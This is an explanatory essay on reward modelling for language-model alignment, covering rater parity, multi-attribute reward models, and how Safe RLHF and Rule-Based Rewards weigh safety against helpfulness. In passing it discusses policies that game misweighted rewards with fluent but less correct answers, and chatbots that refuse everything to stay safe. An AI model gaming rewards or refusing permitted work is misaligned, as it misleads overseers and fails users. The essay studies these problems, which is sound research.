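The small-improvement pattern has simpler explanations than parity, and win rates alone can't rule them out. Suppose half the raters favour restraint by 5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, half favour warmth by the same margin, and all of them score A+ 1.10 points above A. The pooled win rates are then 50 per cent for A over B, 51 per cent for A+ over B and 75 per cent for A+ over A. This pattern appears even though every rater has an ordinary scalar utility and no options are on a par for any of them.

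Or the raters may be making mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model allows for noise, but it assumes the same amount for every pair. A rater will notice the corrected sentence at once when comparing two versions of one letter, but may miss it among the other differences when comparing a plain letter with a warm one. If the noise is ten times as large for unlike letters, A+ beats B only 53 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that reliably from 50 per cent would take well over a thousand comparisons.

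Asking the same raters again would help separate these explanations. Raters who are split into two camps will mostly repeat their answers, while those who are guessing will often change them. But a rater facing options on a par might change her answer too.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, separate true incomparability from limited discernment, where a person has one utility but can't detect small differences in it. Limited discernment can also pass the small-improvement test. Suppose a rater notices only gaps larger than 1, and the letters are worth 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.1 for A+. She can tell A+ from A, but she can't tell either from B. A second improvement of the same size would raise A+ to 2.2, and she would then prefer it to B. If her only problem is discernment, two noticeable improvements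 in a row must always lead her to prefer the improved letter, whereas letters that are on a par could remain so after several improvements.

Philosophers disagree about the cases these explanations don't cover. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Kangyu Wang, 2025) uses Sartre's example of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the student would still find neither option better even if he knew exactly what each would lead to. A minority of philosophers reply that one option is better and the student can't tell which. Preference data couldn't settle the dispute, because both sides expect him to hesitate.

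Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, instead treat the problem as vagueness, like the difficulty of deciding whether a man of middling height is tall. Chang replies that we may settle a vague case by arbitrarily making the concept more precise, and may pick at random between incomparable options, but that the fact that two options are on a par never makes it permissible to flip a coin between them. This is plausible for the choice of a career. But Wang thinks flipping a coin is appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and he seems right. Chang's test is therefore less convincing for the small choices that make up most of a chatbot's work.

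Disagreement among raters may be compatible with parity. Wang draws on a proposal by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They and Wang use "incommensurable" for options that are neither ranked nor equal, which includes what Chang calls parity. On that account, parity may appear in a dataset as an even split among sensible raters. A developer would have to judge whether both groups were reasonable, because a win rate doesn't show that.

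### What could replace the score

The most direct repair is to drop completeness and represent one person by several utilities. In the version Benavoli and colleagues use for their main example, the person rejects an option only if another beats it on every utility. One option in their simulation has utilities of 9.47 and 3.05, and another has 9.1 and 8.88. Neither beats the other on both, so the person keeps both. The person rejects a third option, with utilities of 7.25 and 1.79, because each of the first two beats it on both. From 100 simulated choices, their model recovered the shape of both hidden utilities.

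Two utilities can reproduce the judgements about the condolence letters exactly. A+ scores higher than A on both, while B scores higher than A and A+ on one utility and lower on the other. But if the utilities are just attributes, too many pairs will count as unranked. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Nobody finds this choice hard, but neither option wins on every attribute, because the cake offers something that preventing the Holocaust doesn't.

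Wang therefore proposes an ensemble of reward models that each weigh all the attributes, with slightly different weights. The system prefers an option only if every model does. Suppose the plain letter scores 8 for restraint and 4 for warmth, and the warm letter scores the reverse. One model puts 40 per cent of the weight on restraint and the other puts 60 per cent:

| Plain letter (restraint, warmth) | Plain against warm, 40% on restraint | Plain against warm, 60% on restraint | Verdict |
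|---|---|---|---|
| Original (8, 4) | 5.6 against 6.4 | 6.4 against 5.6 | Hard choice |
| Slightly better (8.5, 4) | 5.8 against 6.4 | 6.7 against 5.6 | Hard choice |
| Much better (10, 5) | 7.0 against 6.4 | 8.0 against 5.6 | Plain letter |

Wang's proposal comes closest to parity of those discussed here. A small improvement to the other letter doesn't settle which is better, but a large one does, even though the warm letter is still warmer. Wang has not tested the proposal, however, and someone must decide which weights are reasonable, for example by allowing 40 to 60 per cent but not 39. Engineers also use ensembles to detect uncertainty, treating disagreement between models as a reason to collect more data. Wang's models would still disagree with each other if the data were perfect, because he assumes that no single set of weights is correct.

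It is harder to say how a policy should learn from such verdicts. Training cannot make A+ more common relative to A while keeping the ratios of A to B and A+ to B unchanged, because those two ratios determine the ratio of A+ to A. A policy's probabilities are numbers on one scale, so they lead to the same contradiction as the scores. The policy could instead stop writing A, because A+ is better, and keep A+ and B in their original ratio.

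A preference model that permits cycles leads to much the same result. It reads two answers together and estimates the chance that the first wins, without scoring each separately. It can fit 50, 50 and 75 per cent exactly. The policy is then optimised towards a mixture of answers that no single answer beats more than half the time. For the letters, the policy never writes A and divides its output between A+ and B in any proportion. For the earlier raters who preferred A to B 80 per cent of the time, B to C 60 per cent and C to A 70 per cent, the mixture is one-sixth A, one-third B and one-half C.

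Such a model can represent cycles, but a cycle isn't parity, because every pair in a cycle has a winner. When the model gives each of two letters a 50 per cent chance, it can't distinguish whether the letters are equal, the letters are on a par, or the raters are divided. But it doesn't have to predict a preference for A+ over B where none exists, which is an advantage over Bradley-Terry.

Another approach gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a small network to refine random noise, step by step, into a possible reward for the answer. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of rewards, which can have several peaks. They report that the peaks are more pronounced where human annotators disagree more, and that policies trained with the model perform better.

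This captures disagreement and uncertainty about one answer at a time. Suppose half the annotators give each letter 0.9 and half give it 0.3. The same half may have given both letters 0.9, so every annotator thinks the letters are equal. Or the annotators who gave the plain letter 0.9 might have given the warm one 0.3, and the rest the reverse, so every annotator has a strong preference. Each letter's distribution of scores is the same in both cases. Each sampled reward is also an ordinary number, so the first of any two samples is still higher than, lower than or equal to the second.

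How the distribution affects a policy depends on how the developer summarises it. Wang, He and colleagues use the average for ordinary training, which reduces the distribution to a scalar again. They also test a cautious score that penalises answers whose rewards vary widely. This score would favour a letter that every annotator finds adequate over one that half of them love, which may be sensible for medical advice but seems a poor rule for condolences. Third, they withhold a verdict when the model is too uncertain. This is the closest of the three to Chang's fourth output, although a mere lack of data would trigger it too.

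*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which cites Chang's 1997 collection on incommensurability, calls for "thick models of value", representations with more structure than a utility or a list of preferences. Such a model might record that the plain letter respects the widow's reserve and that the warm one shows her that others are grieving. This would preserve the reasons the choice is hard, which a chatbot could explain to the user. It would not by itself determine which letter the policy should write, or whether the two are on a par.

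### Who decides when the system has to act

A system that recognises a hard choice still needs a way to proceed. Wang points out that a driverless car might meet many hard choices on one journey, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. He adds that we have long let ordinary software make decisions for us without requiring it to recognise hard choices.

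Chang replies that it is up to us what to do in a hard choice. She told Cherwell that when the reasons for each option don't settle the choice, a person can commit to one and so create a new reason for it. Someone who commits to philosophy then has more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer. People can also drift into the easiest option, though she thinks that would be a shame. She also thinks no machine, however sophisticated, can make the commitment for us. So even a perfect prediction of what someone would commit to can't replace the commitment, because the new reason doesn't exist until they commit.

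The interviewer asked whether this matters if AI gets all the easy cases right. Chang compared such a system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted. The comparison is persuasive for careers and marriages but weak for the driverless car, because choosing between two safe gaps in traffic doesn't make anyone a fuller version of herself.

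Whether a system defers to people also depends on whether it calculates a benefit from doing so. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look imperfectly rational to a system learning from her choices, because she may choose differently on different days. Suppose the system estimates that she makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time. Its plan would be worth either 1 point or −1 point to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system assigns a probability of 100 per cent to the plan being worth 1, the expected value is 1 point for going ahead and 0.8 for asking her. If it assigns equal probability to both values, the expected value is 0 for going ahead and 0.3 for asking. A system that mistakes hard choices for errors therefore has less reason to consult her, unless it is also uncertain about what she wants.

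Consulting the user can be easy for a chatbot, which can show the man both letters, explain how they differ and let him choose. But his choice is difficult to reuse as training data. He may have preferred the plain letter all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over, as Wang observes of the traveller who picks Lisbon, and the record of his choice is the same in each case. If the developer logs that choice as one more comparison, training will push the reward model towards scoring plain letters higher for everyone.

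## Separate scores for separate attributes: multi-attribute reward models

Raters can score each letter for correctness, coherence, length and so on, instead of only choosing between two letters, and a reward model can learn to predict each score. This is the most direct way to build a vector reward, but it helps only if the scores measure different things.

### One network with several outputs

A multi-attribute model widens the reward model's last layer so that it has one output per attribute, and all the outputs share the rest of the network. Training minimises the squared error between the outputs and the raters' marks:

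$$\min_{\theta,\, W}\; \mathbb{E}\left\| W^{\top} f_\theta(x,y) - \mathbf{a} \right\|^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x,y)$ is the final internal state for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, $W$ has one column of weights per attribute, and $\mathbf{a}$ lists the marks.

Marks preserve the strength of a preference. They also put answers to different prompts on the same scale, which Bradley-Terry training does not do because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

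### From Fine-Grained RLHF to ArmoRM

Fine-Grained RLHF (2023) assessed long answers to questions for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and attached feedback to segments of the text. Later in 2023, Wang, Dong and colleagues released *HelpSteer*, a set of 37,120 answers that about 200 people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They wanted to stop models from learning to prefer long answers merely because long answers tend to win comparisons.

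They trained a model to predict the marks, used it to label other answers, and trained a policy to write an answer that would earn whatever marks the prompt specified. They did not add the marks up into a reward. In use, they set creativity, humour and toxicity, which came from another dataset, to 0 and every other attribute to 4.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs trained on eight datasets. To combine the outputs into a single score, a smaller gating network reads the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. It should put a lot of weight on safety when a prompt might draw out a dangerous answer, and on helpfulness when the prompt is a mathematics problem. The gating network learns from ordinary comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry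 loss, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

For any one prompt, the final score is still a weighted sum, so good style can make up for an error. The gating network also sets the weights from the prompt alone, so a dangerous reply to a harmless-looking question about gardening does not increase the weight on safety.

Wang and colleagues found that most of their 19 outputs correlated highly with verbosity. The weights on these outputs cannot be negative, so weighting alone cannot cancel out the correlation. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each output, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. The correlation may return on other data.

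RewardBench is a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model is right if it scores the better one higher. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on it, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model whose network it reused. But ArmoRM had also had further training on about 585,000 rated examples and a million comparisons, so the result does not show how much the separate outputs contributed.

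### Training on comparisons and marks together

Collecting reliable marks takes a lot of work. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three raters per answer and discarded about half of the annotations, which left 21,362 marked answers. Comparisons are much easier to collect in bulk. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained one network on both. The model, SMORM, has one output for comparisons and a set of attribute outputs. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons plus the squared error on the marks. The comparisons and marks don't need to cover the same prompts or answers. After training, a developer can use the comparison output alone, the average of the attribute outputs, or the average of both.

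The idea is that the marks train the shared network to represent differences in attributes such as correctness and coherence, which the comparison output can then use instead of superficial signs of quality. The comparisons, which are far more numerous, also help the network distinguish good answers from bad ones, and this makes the attribute outputs more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems in support. One concerns the comparison score $r_s$ and the average attribute score $r_m$, and holds that

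$$r_m \geq c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$, provided that the two kinds of score are positively correlated in a suitable sense. They conclude that an answer with a high comparison score must also have decent attributes. I think this proves very little. The theorem assumes that the network's internal states are bounded, so both scores are bounded too, and any two bounded scores satisfy the inequality if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. It also covers only the average, so one attribute can be terrible while the others make up for it.

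The other, more useful theorem shows that, with enough data, training both kinds of output jointly gives each a smaller expected error than training it alone, because both datasets help to estimate the shared network. The result assumes that one set of network parameters is right for both tasks.

The most interesting tests used prompts unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on one collection of comparisons, then took the policy's prompts from another. They optimised answers by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers (up to 405 here) and keeps the one with the highest score. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

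ODIN, a rival method that separates only quality from length, got worse on this stand-in during reinforcement learning. GRM, which trains the reward model to generate text as well as score it, improved under reinforcement learning but got worse in best-of-$n$ sampling as $n$ grew. Two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, kept improving in both tests when their scores were combined. In best-of-$n$ sampling, however, they did worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model because the attribute model was weak. SMORM did best in both tests, and its comparison output alone did about as well as both kinds of output together.

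So the attribute scores can improve a reward even if the policy receives only one number. But with a stronger 7-billion-parameter network, the plain Bradley-Terry model and GRM showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts either, although SMORM still scored higher. Joint training may matter less as reward models improve.

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar test. These results are for models trained on 40,000 comparisons, on HelpSteer2's marks, or on both:

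| Score tested | Benchmark | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison output, 2B network | RewardBench | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Average of attributes, 2B network | RewardBench | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Average of attributes, 7B network | RewardBench | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Average of attributes, 7B network | RM-Bench | 52.0 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the attribute outputs were poor until training included comparisons. The joint models were also trained on more data, which may explain part of the gain. Most of the comparison output's improvement came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 66.2 to 81.1 per cent, even though HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings.

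Zhang and colleagues also advertise that their 7-billion-parameter model beats one with 70 billion, but the difference, 89.0 to 88.8, is well within chance on a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. I find it more striking that, with the same training data, their 7B model scored 79.9 when they averaged its attribute outputs and 89.0 when they added a gating network like ArmoRM's. If the outputs had been exact copies of one another, changing their weights would have made no difference.

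### When a good answer gets high marks for everything

Some of the scores are still almost duplicates. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.943, up from 0.853 in the original HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues think this is because newer models nearly always write coherently, so an answer's helpfulness depends mainly on its factual accuracy. Raters who like an answer may also score it higher on every attribute. Correctness scores account for 89 per cent of the variation in helpfulness scores, and some of the remaining 11 per cent must be noise, since raters disagreed about both.

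Other scores are more distinct. Helpfulness correlates with coherence at 0.50 and with verbosity at only 0.06, so HelpSteer2 gives a model a good chance to learn that longer answers are not necessarily better.

To see what a high correlation does, suppose raters mark a medical chatbot's answers for correctness $c$ and clarity $k$. Rescale both marks to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose they correlate at 0.95. The raters' overall mark, apart from noise, is

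$$q = 0.8c + 0.2k$$

A developer has to estimate these weights from the data. If she swaps them, her total will differ from the true one by $0.6(c-k)$, which is usually tiny because $c$ and $k$ are nearly always close. The two totals correlate at 0.98. If the marks follow a normal distribution, both totals give the same winner in 94 comparisons out of 100, and in the other six the candidates have nearly equal totals.

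The data determine the sum of the weights much better than the difference between them, because

$$\text{Var}(c+k) = 2(1+0.95) = 3.9, \qquad \text{Var}(c-k) = 2(1-0.95) = 0.1$$

If the developer has 100 marked answers and the noise in the overall mark has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.10 for the sum of the weights but 0.63 for their difference. The true difference is 0.6, so about one time in six the developer would wrongly conclude that clarity matters more than correctness.

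With 10,000 answers, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.06, so a big dataset would be enough to answer the question if there were only two attributes and the weights never changed. But ArmoRM has to learn 19 weights, which vary from prompt to prompt.

*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats the weights as a direction in space and measures how much changing that direction affects the total scores. When the weights for helpfulness and verbosity were turned by 5 or 10 degrees, the new totals correlated with the old ones at about 0.98 to 0.99. In the medical example, moving all the weight from correctness to clarity, a turn of 90 degrees, would still leave a correlation of 0.95.

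Now suppose the developer trains a policy with the weights reversed. The policy finds a smooth, confident style of answer that is 2 standard deviations clearer than average and 1 standard deviation less correct. The reward for this answer is

$$0.2(-1) + 0.8(2) = 1.4$$

while its true quality is $0.8(-1) + 0.2(2) = -0.4$. With $\beta = 0.5$ in the KL-penalised objective, the optimal policy makes such answers about 16 times as common relative to average ones as they were before training. With the right weights they would become less than half as common. The raters almost certainly never saw an answer like this, because its gap of 3 between clarity and correctness is more than nine standard deviations from the usual gap.

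Correct weights don't help if the outputs are near-copies of each other. A network could predict correctness as 0.95 times clarity and still account for 90 per cent of the variation in the correctness marks. It would give the smooth answer 1.9 for correctness instead of −1, and the correctly weighted total would be 1.92.

Whenever features always occur together, collecting more answers of the same kind is an inefficient way to tell their effects apart. It is better to collect accurate answers in clumsy prose and fluent answers with mistakes. If correctness and clarity varied independently across just 100 marked answers, the standard error of the difference between their weights would be 0.14 instead of 0.63.

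### Looking for the attributes inside the network

A reward model might keep attributes apart internally even if its outputs agree on most answers. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark, MRMBench, to test this. They freeze a reward model, take its final internal state for each answer, and train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict one attribute from it. The six attributes are harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each has roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples. The easy version has two labels per attribute, such as correct and incorrect, and the hard version adds one in between.

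The probe needs only the internal state, so it also works on single-score models. Among the 8-billion-parameter reward models that Huo and colleagues list, the best averaged 79.6 per cent accuracy on the easy version and 67.0 on the hard one. The baseline, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged 75.2 and 62.0. On the hard version, the best model's accuracy was 87.3 per cent for harmlessness but 51.5 for correctness. No model ranked high on all six attributes.

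Reward models therefore contain more information about attributes than their single scores show. ArmoRM, for example, computes all 19 of its outputs from the frozen network of a single-score model. But a probe can succeed even if the reward doesn't depend on the information it detects. The labels for five of the attributes come from HelpSteer, so a probe could do well on both correctness and helpfulness just by detecting good answers. The probes for five reward models scored exactly 90.9 per cent on the easy complexity task, probably because they gave every answer the more common label.

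Huo and colleagues then trained policies against ten reward models, and found that a reward model's accuracy on each attribute had a correlation above 0.8 with the policy's results on that attribute. The ten models came from two base networks and five amounts of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. More data could have improved both the probes and the policies, so the correlation may not show that representing an attribute well helps the policy.

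They had more direct evidence that the internal states are useful. In another training run, they discarded any answer whose internal state was far from every typical example of the six attributes, assuming its reward was unreliable. The resulting policy beat the starting model 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.3 per cent for ordinary training and 54.3 per cent when they discarded the same number of answers at random.

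In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether a multi-attribute model uses different parts of its network for different attributes. He ran ArmoRM and Skywork, a single-score model of the same size, on comparisons that tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. For each attribute, he listed the ten components that contributed most to the score, then measured how much each model's lists overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork and 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM.

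That suggests some real separation, but not for every attribute. Nadaf also compared the directions that represent the four attributes inside each network, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The similarities in ArmoRM ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so its closest pair was more alike than Skywork's closest pair, which had a similarity of 0.92. The components with the largest contributions also don't necessarily cause the score. Nadaf tested one pair of good and bad answers per attribute, swapping components' activity between the two answers, and the largest effects often came from other components.

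### Separate models for legal writing

Developers can also give each attribute its own network, as some do for safety. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for three dimensions of Chinese legal writing. Style is how closely the language resembles that of real judgments. Element is whether the answer covers the right parties, facts, statutes and decision, and Chain is whether the reasoning is complete, correct, well ordered and free of repetition.

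Their scoring makes it harder for a good impression on one dimension to raise the scores on the others. A formula scores style from features such as legal vocabulary and sentence length, without considering the case, so a better legal argument cannot raise the style score unless it also changes the wording. A language model scores Element, and either rules or a judge are used for Chain, depending on the task. Cai and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons and trained a Bradley-Terry reward model for each dimension.

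Running three networks takes a lot of compute, so they also merged them into one. All three models started from the same network, and the merged model adds together the changes that training made to each. These changes were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03 in absolute value, which gave some reason to hope that they wouldn't interfere with each other.

Cai and colleagues tested the reward models on choosing real legal text over generated text for Style, and on choosing the best of five models' answers for the other two:

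| Dimension | No reward model | Own reward model | Merged model | General Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.00 | 81.75 | 69.75 | 78.50 |
| Element | 49.63 | 66.32 | 65.77 | 68.04 |
| Chain | 45.41 | 50.46 | 46.84 | 50.19 |

Merging lost almost none of the improvement on Element but more than two thirds of it on Chain, so even nearly unrelated changes can evidently interfere with each other. Skywork, a general-purpose model that gives a single score, came close to the specialist legal models on Style and Chain and beat them on Element, although it had much more training data. The specialists' main advantage is that a developer knows what each score is supposed to measure.

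They also worked as training signals. Reinforcement learning with the Element model raised the policy's Element score from 60.62 to 66.66, while a reward based on the final answer raised it only to 60.86. The gain on Chain was much smaller, from 55.99 to 56.40. But Cai and colleagues trained a separate policy for each dimension and reported its results only on that dimension, so we can't tell whether, for example, a policy trained for better legal style became worse at legal reasoning.

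## Safety and helpfulness scored apart: three ways of combining them

Training a policy for one attribute can make it worse at another. For example, a chatbot can be made safe by having it refuse every request, but then it is useless, and if it answers every request it will eventually help someone commit a crime. Several teams have therefore scored safety and helpfulness separately, but reinforcement learning still needs a single signal for each answer. Safe RLHF gets this signal by limiting the average harm, Rule-Based Rewards by adding the scores, and safe-completions training by multiplying them.

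### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars without the keys. A chatbot could give full instructions, refuse in one sentence, or describe the common methods in general terms and explain how owners can protect themselves. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, $h$, and another for safety, $s$:

| Answer | $(h, s)$ | Sum, $3h + s$ | Product, $h \times s$ | Safety of at least 0.95? |
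|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.8 | 0.09 | No |
| Bare refusal | (0.1, 1.0) | 1.3 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Safe partial answer | (0.6, 0.9) | 2.7 | 0.54 | No |

With triple weight on helpfulness, the full instructions have the highest sum. The partial answer has the highest product, and only the refusal meets a safety floor of 0.95.

The settings matter as much as the rule. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight 1, the partial answer has the highest sum for any $w$ between 0.2 and about 2.7. A floor of 0.9 would also admit the partial answer, which would then be chosen for its helpfulness. The rules differ more in how they treat an answer that fails completely on safety. With $w = 3$, an answer with scores of (0.9, 0) has a sum of 2.7, level with the partial answer, but its product is 0 and it fails any floor above 0.

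### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first labelled each answer safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for each quality. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete and well-organised reply ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

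The workers agreed with one another more often when Dai and colleagues asked about helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, but only 61.7 per cent on a single overall preference.

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, $R$. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a cost model, $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. For each pair, its loss is

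$$-\log \sigma(C_1 - C_2) - \log \sigma(z_1 C_1) - \log \sigma(z_2 C_2)$$

where answer 1 is the more harmful of the two, and each label $z$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It fixes only the gaps between scores, so on its own it couldn't tell a developer where harm begins. The other two terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. A cost of −3 then means, roughly, a 95 per cent chance that a worker would label the answer safe.

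The cost model seems to need both comparisons and safety labels. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. Without the labels, the cost would have no zero point separating safe responses from unsafe ones, so there would be nothing to set a limit against.

Ideally, the policy would maximise helpfulness while every answer it could give had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues settled for a limit on the average:

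$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] \leq -d$$

They trained in three rounds, with $d$ set to 0 in the first and 3 in the other two. To enforce the limit, they trained the policy on $R - \lambda C$, together with the usual KL penalty, and kept adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k \left(\bar{C} + d\right)$$

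Here $\bar{C}$ is a running average of the cost of recent answers, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. In the first round, $\lambda$ started at 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.01. If the average cost were 5 above the limit, $\lambda$ would rise to 1.05 and harm would count for slightly more. If it were 5 below, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.95. The policy still maximises a weighted sum at each step, but the developer chooses the limit and the training procedure adjusts the weight to try to meet it.

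### What an average limit allows

Because the limit applies to the average cost rather than to the cost of every answer, very safe answers can offset a harmful one. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, so a policy that gives a plainly harmful answer one time in ten can meet even the stricter limit.

A limit on average safety also gives a different result from the per-answer floor on the car-theft question. Suppose average safety must be at least 0.95, ignoring the KL penalty. The refusal scores 1.0 for safety and the partial answer 0.9, so a policy that gives each of them half the time just meets the limit. Its helpfulness averages 0.35, the most that any mixture within the limit can achieve. Under this policy, two users who ask the same question may get different answers, one a refusal and the other a partial answer, purely by chance. The multiplier on safety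 at this point is 5, because $h + 5s$ is 5.1 for both the refusal and the partial answer and only 1.4 for the full instructions.

Because the limit applies to average safety across all prompts, harmless questions loosen it for dangerous ones. If three users in four ask harmless questions and get perfectly safe answers, the average safety of replies to the car-theft question can drop to 0.8. The policy then gains the most helpfulness by giving the full instructions one time in eight and the partial answer otherwise. Adding more everyday prompts to the training mix without changing the limit therefore makes the chatbot more likely to explain car theft.

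### How well the limit worked

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. From the second training round on, researchers attacked the current model with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training prompts. Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent.

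Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means it would beat Alpaca-7B in about 89 per cent of comparisons on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. These are large gains, but Alpaca-7B was a weak baseline, since it gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts.

A more informative test compared the moving multiplier with fixed weights. Dai and colleagues trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved either safety or helpfulness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Safe RLHF still had higher win rates when GPT-4 judged the responses.

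A fixed weight might still do as well. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy under an average limit is normally also the best policy for some fixed weight, which is the value where the multiplier would settle. The seven fixed weights tested may have missed that value, or the changing weight may have helped the policy learn. Either way, setting a limit has a considerable practical advantage, because a developer can more easily say how much harm is tolerable than how many units of helpfulness a unit of harm is worth.

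Later researchers have mostly criticized the use of average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the limit with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) objects that an average can hide rare catastrophes. Its method requires the new policy to be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost. If the reference never exceeded a cost of 5, the one answer in ten with a cost of 6 would break this rule, however safe the other nine were. But a reference policy that often gives harmful answers would set a weak standard.

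None of these guarantees can be more reliable than the cost model. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model put 85.9 per cent of test answers on the correct side of zero, so it misclassified about one in seven.

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and a policy, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises it for needing so much memory and computing. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that supervised learning alone, with 30,000 training examples, produced harmlessness comparable to that of the Safe RLHF models. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model or a cost model. SafeDPO first reverses the preference in every pair where people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

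If raters preferred the full car-theft instructions to the refusal, SafeDPO would record the refusal as the winner. This resembles strict priority for safety, but it merges the safety and helpfulness judgements again before training starts.

Other methods leave the policy's weights unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer, so a developer can change the trade-off without retraining the model.

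### Rule-Based Rewards: fitting the weights of a sum

Dai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide which of two answers was more harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) wanted tighter control over what counted as a good response. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* describes annotators who favoured answers giving the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. Correcting such a habit usually requires collecting new labels.

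Their system starts from a written policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses. Requests for criminal advice, hateful content or illegal sexual content get a hard refusal, which briefly apologizes and says the model can't help. Users who talk about harming themselves get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help. Other requests, including questions that merely mention a dangerous subject, get a proper answer.

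Mu and colleagues then break each response into propositions, statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". In a simplified version of their rules, an answer to a criminal request is ideal if it refuses without judging the user, less good if it refuses and lectures, and unacceptable if it complies. The real system has five classes, including one for illogical replies and one for disallowed content.

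A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. To get the probability of a class, the system multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define it and rescales the results so that the classes sum to one. All these probabilities are the features $\phi_i$, of which there are between 18 and 23 depending on the type of response. A weighted sum of them goes on top of the score from an existing reward model, which has learned only from judgements of helpfulness:

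$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Nobody has to guess the weights. For each of about 6,700 prompts, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of known quality, for example one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. They chose the weights to minimise the average, over pairs in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$, of

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\right)$$

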